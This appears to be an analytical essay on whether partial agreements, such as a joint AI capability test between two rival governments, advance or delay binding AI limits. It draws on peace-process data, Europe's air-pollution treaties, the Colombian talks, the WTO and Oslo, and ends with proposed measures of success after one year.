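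Some methods that help parties reach an agreement do less to calm the dispute. Beardsley, Biswas and colleagues (2006), in *Mediation Style and Crisis Outcomes*, studied international crises from 1918 to 2001. Mediators who used pressure and incentives had the strongest effect on whether the parties reached a formal agreement, while those who mainly helped the parties communicate did the most to reduce tension lastingly. An AI agreement that officials hurry to finish before a summit may therefore be a poor guide to how the two governments will get on afterwards.

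Some evidence also suggests that interim measures can relieve the pressure to settle. Greig and Diehl found that peacekeeping forces discouraged diplomacy and made a settlement less likely, more clearly in wars between states than in civil wars. The comparison with AI is loose. Peacekeepers make it less harmful to leave a dispute unsettled because they stop much of the fighting, whereas a shared test does not stop AI agents from breaking into computer systems. A shared test could still lead voters and legislators to press less hard for a settlement.

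### Partial agreements in peace processes

Researchers at the University of Edinburgh collect peace agreements in a database called PA-X. The current version contains 2,055 agreements from more than 150 peace processes between 1990 and 2024. It classifies partial agreements separately from ceasefires, agreements on how to negotiate, comprehensive settlements and agreements on implementation (Bell and Badanjak 2019, *Introducing PA-X*).

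Parties do not always go through these stages in order. They may return to talks about talks even after a comprehensive agreement, according to PeaceRep's *PA-X Local Peace Agreements Database and Dataset*. Comprehensive agreements have also become rarer, and many settlements are "inconclusive and fleeting", as Badanjak (2021) observed in *PA-X Peace Agreements Database*. Negotiators who sign a partial agreement today have less reason to expect a comprehensive one to follow than they did in the 1990s.

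Madhav Joshi and his colleagues at the University of Notre Dame reached a more hopeful conclusion. They compared 51 kinds of provision in 42 comprehensive and 236 partial agreements, and concluded that partial agreements may help parties reach comprehensive ones and could serve as a blueprint for negotiators (University of Notre Dame, *Partial peace deals may facilitate comprehensive accords, offering roadmap for policymakers, practitioners*). This supports the idea of a ready-made annex. But to find out whether partial agreements make a full settlement more likely, researchers also have to count the processes that produced partial agreements and then collapsed.

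That count depends on where one process ends and the next begins. Kapshuk (2021) compared how two major datasets assign agreements to peace processes and found differences between them and inconsistencies within each. If researchers assign a failed partial agreement to an earlier process, the later, successful process looks better than it was.

### Why easier disputes mislead

Even a perfect count would leave a selection problem, because parties to an easy dispute are more likely both to reach a partial agreement and to settle the rest. In a hypothetical set of 100 disputes, 50 are easy and 50 are hard, and 80 per cent of the easy ones end in a full settlement, compared with 20 per cent of the hard ones. Partial agreements have no effect on these rates, but the parties reach them in 40 of the easy disputes and only 10 of the hard ones.

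| | Easy disputes settled | Hard disputes settled | All disputes settled |
|---|---|---|---|
| With a partial agreement | 32 of 40 | 2 of 10 | 34 of 50 (68 per cent) |
| Without one | 8 of 10 | 8 of 40 | 16 of 50 (32 per cent) |

Partial agreements seem to double the chance of a settlement, although they did nothing.

Selection can also make a useful method look bad. *Overcoming obstacles to peace* (Gartner and Bercovitch, 2006) analysed more than 1,400 settlements and found that those reached with a mediator were more likely to be short-lived, unless non-state groups were involved. The paper's explanation was that mediators get the toughest cases, while mediation itself helps settlements last. In *The influence of directive strategies on settlement duration* (Gartner), a standard analysis found no effect of forceful mediation on how long settlements lasted, because the difficulty of the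 cases in which mediators used it offset its benefits.

Statisticians can correct for some of this if they can measure how hard a dispute was initially. There are too few AI agreements to try this, and the members of the evaluation network were on good terms from the start. The best alternative is to look closely at a few cases and ask what would probably have happened without the partial agreement.

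### Europe's air pollution

In the 1970s Scandinavian governments complained that sulphur from other countries' chimneys was acidifying their lakes. European governments began a joint programme called EMEP to measure the pollution and calculate where it came from. In 1979 they signed a convention on air pollution that set no specific cuts. In September 1984 they adopted a protocol to fund EMEP, and in July 1985 they adopted another in Helsinki to cut sulphur by at least 30 per cent from 1980 levels by 1993.

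The dates are misleading because they make this look like a model partial agreement, in which governments pay for measurement one year and accept limits the next. Ten countries had already promised 30 per cent cuts at a meeting in Ottawa in March 1984, six months before the funding protocol. West Germany, a large polluter that had resisted cuts, changed its position in 1982 after reports that its forests were dying. The funding protocol did not enter into force until 1988, after the sulphur protocol had done so.

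The measurements did help in another way, because the texts of later agreements relied on them as a ready-made annex. The Helsinki protocol let a country cut either its emissions or the amount that crossed its borders, which suited the Soviet Union because it could concentrate on its western regions. Checking the cross-border amount required calculations of where the sulphur went, and the protocol gave EMEP the job of supplying them. In 1994 governments used EMEP's data again to set a different target for each country.

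The funding protocol did not commit anyone to the cuts. The United Kingdom and the United States joined it but refused to sign the sulphur protocol.

By 1993 the parties to the Helsinki protocol had together cut their sulphur emissions by more than half, but they may have planned to do so anyway. In 2005 Evan Ringquist and Tatiana Kostadinova compared countries that had ratified the protocol with those that had not, and allowed for the differences between the two groups. The ratifying countries had cut more, but the protocol itself had no detectable effect.

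George Downs, David Rocke and Peter Barsoom had warned of this in 1996, in "Is the Good News about Compliance Good News about Cooperation?". They were answering scholars who had concluded that enforcement matters little because states usually comply with treaties. Downs and his colleagues defined a treaty's depth as how far it makes states depart from what they would have done without it. They argued that compliance is often high because treaties are shallow. States can gain more by cheating on a deeper treaty, so the punishment has to be stronger.

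A shared AI test is shallow in this sense. If B breaks the rules, A can stop sending its results, and that threat is probably enough to keep B following them. If B kept a promise to stop training a model, its companies could lose their lead, and B would hardly accept that to keep receiving A's test scores. Ten years of faithful testing would therefore give A very little evidence about whether B would obey a limit.

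Shallow agreements can still be useful. EMEP was shallow too, and the negotiators of 1985 and 1994 needed it. But the argument does mean that A and B should not offer a good record of compliance as proof that they are ready for a treaty.

### Colombia, the WTO and Oslo

The Colombian government and the FARC guerrillas began talks in Havana in November 2012 with a short agenda. They reached partial accords on land in May 2013, political participation in November 2013 and illegal drugs in May 2014. None of the accords would take effect until the two sides had agreed on the whole agenda. They published the three texts in September 2014, partly to stop rumours about what they had conceded.

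The accords became chapters of the final agreement of 2016. Voters rejected that agreement in October by 50.2 to 49.8 per cent, and the two sides revised it within weeks and sent it to Congress instead of holding a second referendum. The partial accords made the revision much easier because the negotiators could amend existing chapters. Yet rural Colombians had waited more than three years for any benefit from the land accord. The single undertaking suited the Havana talks because both sides wanted a complete settlement, whereas the United States does not want one on AI.

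WTO members did the opposite in 2013, when they took the customs agreement out of the stalled Doha Round. The agreement was worth having in itself. The WTO estimated in 2015 that full implementation would cut trade costs by an average of 14 per cent. Many also hoped it would revive the round, and ministers asked for a work programme on the remaining subjects within 12 months. Members missed that deadline, and in December 2015 their ministers openly disagreed about whether to continue the round.

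Rich countries had wanted easier customs procedures, so developing countries gave up leverage by agreeing to them separately. India later blocked the agreement to try to regain some of that leverage. But the round had been close to collapse since 2008, and refusing a separate deal would most likely have left its members with neither a customs agreement nor a completed round.

The Oslo process shows how severe lock-in can be. In September 1993 Israel and the Palestine Liberation Organization agreed on five years of interim Palestinian self-government. They left Jerusalem, refugees, settlements, security and borders for talks that were to start by the third year. Under the agreement, the interim arrangements were not to prejudice the final outcome.

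That clause protected each side's legal position but could not stop conditions in the territory from changing. The number of Israeli settlers in the West Bank, excluding East Jerusalem, grew from about 110,000 in 1993 to about 190,000 in 2000. Palestinian militants bombed Israeli buses, and in 1995 an Israeli extremist killed Prime Minister Yitzhak Rabin. The interim period expired in May 1999, the Camp David summit failed in July 2000, and a Palestinian uprising began that September. The two sides had agreed in 1995 to divide the West Bank into zones as a temporary measure, and that division is still in place.

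Bercovitch, in *Mediation Success or Failure*, used Oslo as an example of talks on which there may be as many opinions as commentators. Critics say it gave both leaderships a reason to postpone the hardest decisions while opponents on each side worked to make those decisions impossible. Defenders reply that the parties could not have agreed on Jerusalem in 1993 either, and that they lost years to violence and a change of government. Beardsley, in *Mediation Dilemma*, cites Oslo as a case of a wider trade-off, in which mediation can stop bloodshed now but makes a relapse more likely later, especially when the mediator applies heavy pressure.

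Oslo went worse than EMEP mainly because of what could happen before the open issues were settled. Governments that shared sulphur measurements did not gain or lose territory in the meantime. In the West Bank, one side could improve its position every month, and the interim agreement left it in control of the land where it did so. A and B should ask whether their test agreement would also help one side improve its position while other issues remain open. Both can train stronger models during the year, but they could do that without an agreement.

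Oslo also shows a risk in keeping an old arrangement in force until the parties agree on a new one. A party that prefers the old arrangement only has to delay. This approach is otherwise sensible for an AI test, and A and B lose little by accepting the risk while no duty depends on the test. Once a duty does, they should let an independent panel replace the test if they miss the deadline for agreeing on a new one.

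### Tests first, limits first, or neither

Bucknall, Siddiqui and colleagues (2025), in *In Which Areas of Technical AI Safety Could Geopolitical Rivals Cooperate?*, make the most careful case for cooperating on particular kinds of technical work. The 22 researchers considered the risks that cooperation might advance AI capabilities in general, help the rival in particular, expose secrets, or let someone do damage, for example by hiding a backdoor in shared software. They judged that rivals could cooperate more easily on shared protocols and verification methods, such as ways to check how much computing power a company used, than on evaluations and infrastructure.

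Protocols carry little risk because they mostly record what both sides already know. A joint evaluation is riskier because a rival can learn from it how to get more out of its own models or what a government knows about hacking. The clause that A and B signed counts as a protocol, while their private hacking tasks belong with the evaluations. Bucknall and colleagues do not rule out joint evaluations but suggest less sensitive subjects, such as whether a model produces false or biased content.

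The paper leaves the benefits of cooperation to later research, so its ranking can't show that technical work leads to limits. It does predict that trusted international agreements will depend on verification at every technical level. If so, a treaty would need this technical work no matter who did it first.

Other analysts favour small steps because they see nothing bigger on offer. Sam Bresnick of Georgetown University told VOA that a conversation about risks was "the low-hanging fruit", and Melanie Sisson of Brookings said that even a modest agreement could be a foundation for later cooperation. George Chen of the Asia Group, a consultancy, argued in The Straits Times' *Trump, Xi signal closeness in Shenzhen even as trade, tech disputes linger* that easy deals build trust. But he was recommending farm trade, which he contrasted with AI and chips, and a test agreement is easy only compared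 with an AI treaty.

Campaigners for red lines want governments to agree on prohibitions first. In September 2025 more than 200 prominent scientists, politicians and others signed the Global Call for AI Red Lines, which urged governments to agree on enforceable limits by the end of 2026. Yassamin Ansari, a Democratic member of the US Congress, wants Congress to pause advanced AI development and ban artificial superintelligence, and wrote that this "can't wait until 2027", according to VOA. On this view, if governments spend years on test methods, the systems they meant to limit may already exist by the time they finish.

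The usual objection is that nobody can enforce a limit without a way to measure it. The campaigners can answer that some limits need little measurement. Presidents Biden and Xi did not need a common test before agreeing in 2024 that humans should control decisions to use nuclear weapons, though neither government can check whether the other complies. The campaigners' answer is fair for a few narrow rules, but a limit on how well a model may hack does need a test.

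The campaigners argue that if negotiators start with tests, ministers will stop there. Sisson would presumably reply that a working channel makes the next step easier, and EMEP is some evidence for that. But dying forests put pressure on negotiators in the air pollution talks, and a test agreement does not create that kind of pressure by itself.

The two camps overlap. Yoshua Bengio, a leading AI researcher, signed the call for red lines and also co-wrote the paper on technical cooperation with 21 others.

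Some doubt that either a technical agreement or a treaty would hold. Chris McGuire of the Council on Foreign Relations, an American research institute, said that the limited results of the September summit may already be close to the most that US-China relations allow, VOA reported. He thinks China is behind in AI but close enough to believe it can catch up. Kyle Chan told AFP that Trump's confidence in the American lead gives him room to approve talks, according to The Straits Times. If so, a Chinese breakthrough could make talks harder for him to approve.

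Theory also gives reason for doubt. In "Why Arms Control Is So Rare" (2020), Andrew Coe and Jane Vaynman argued that inspections thorough enough to catch cheating may also reveal enough to threaten the inspected country's security. One reply is that parties can limit what inspectors see. Bucknall and colleagues point to the Open Skies Treaty, under which countries photographed each other's territory from aircraft using only approved sensors with a fixed resolution. The United States left that treaty in 2020 and Russia in 2021, but it had been in force since 2002, and an AI test procedure that lasted half as long would be a major success. McGuire himself thinks dialogue could help both governments understand the risks and build some confidence.

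Much of this disagreement depends on what a partial agreement would displace. The United States rejects binding AI limits whether or not it tests models with China, so joint testing would do little to reduce the chances of a treaty. The danger is greater in the weapons talks. Most governments there want binding rules, and more technical work before 2028 could give the others an excuse to wait. Supporters of limits should therefore oppose partial agreements in some forums and welcome them in others.

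### Signs after one year

A and B should choose their signs before they sign, because afterwards each will be tempted to pick whatever suits its case. These would be useful:

| Sign | Good evidence | Poor evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Citation in later texts | A contract, reporting form or draft standard uses the agreed term or names the test version | A communiqué welcomes the agreement |
| Fewer disputed passages | Delegates settle passages that were in brackets | Delegates delete the difficult paragraphs |
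| Repeated joint tests | A second test goes ahead after a result that one government disliked | The same easy test produces another press release |
| Use during an incident | A duty officer calls within the agreed time and the other side accepts the classification | Nobody calls, and nobody knows whether anything happened |
| Survival of a quarrel | Engineers keep exchanging results during a dispute over trade or chips | Meetings continue while relations are good |

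The US-China trade truce runs until 10 January 2027, so the last of these signs could soon appear in their AI dialogue. The incident channel may take longer to judge. If no serious incident occurs in a year, the governments can hold an unannounced drill and time the response.

A change in these signs may have other causes. Suppose A and B start the year with 20 disputed passages on testing and 20 on chips. A year later, 8 remain on testing and 15 on chips. The governments had no partial agreement on chips, so the 5 passages they settled there probably reflect generally better relations. Subtracting those 5 from the 12 they settled on testing leaves 7 that the agreement might explain. Even 7 may be too many, since A and B chose testing partly because it was easier.

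Officials should look for harm with equal care. They can record each time a minister cites the agreement as a reason to refuse a limit, or a government demands a concession for renewing the test. They can also ask the engineers privately whether they would still choose the same test. If most say no and the test has not changed, lock-in has begun.

Of these signs, use in a real incident deserves the most weight, because someone relied on the agreement when a mistake could have had serious consequences. A second test after an unwelcome result comes next. Citations are easy to collect and arrange, so even a dozen should count for less than one difficult phone call between the parties. If, after a year, the only new document that mentions the test is the announcement of its renewal, A and B should spend the engineers' time on something else.
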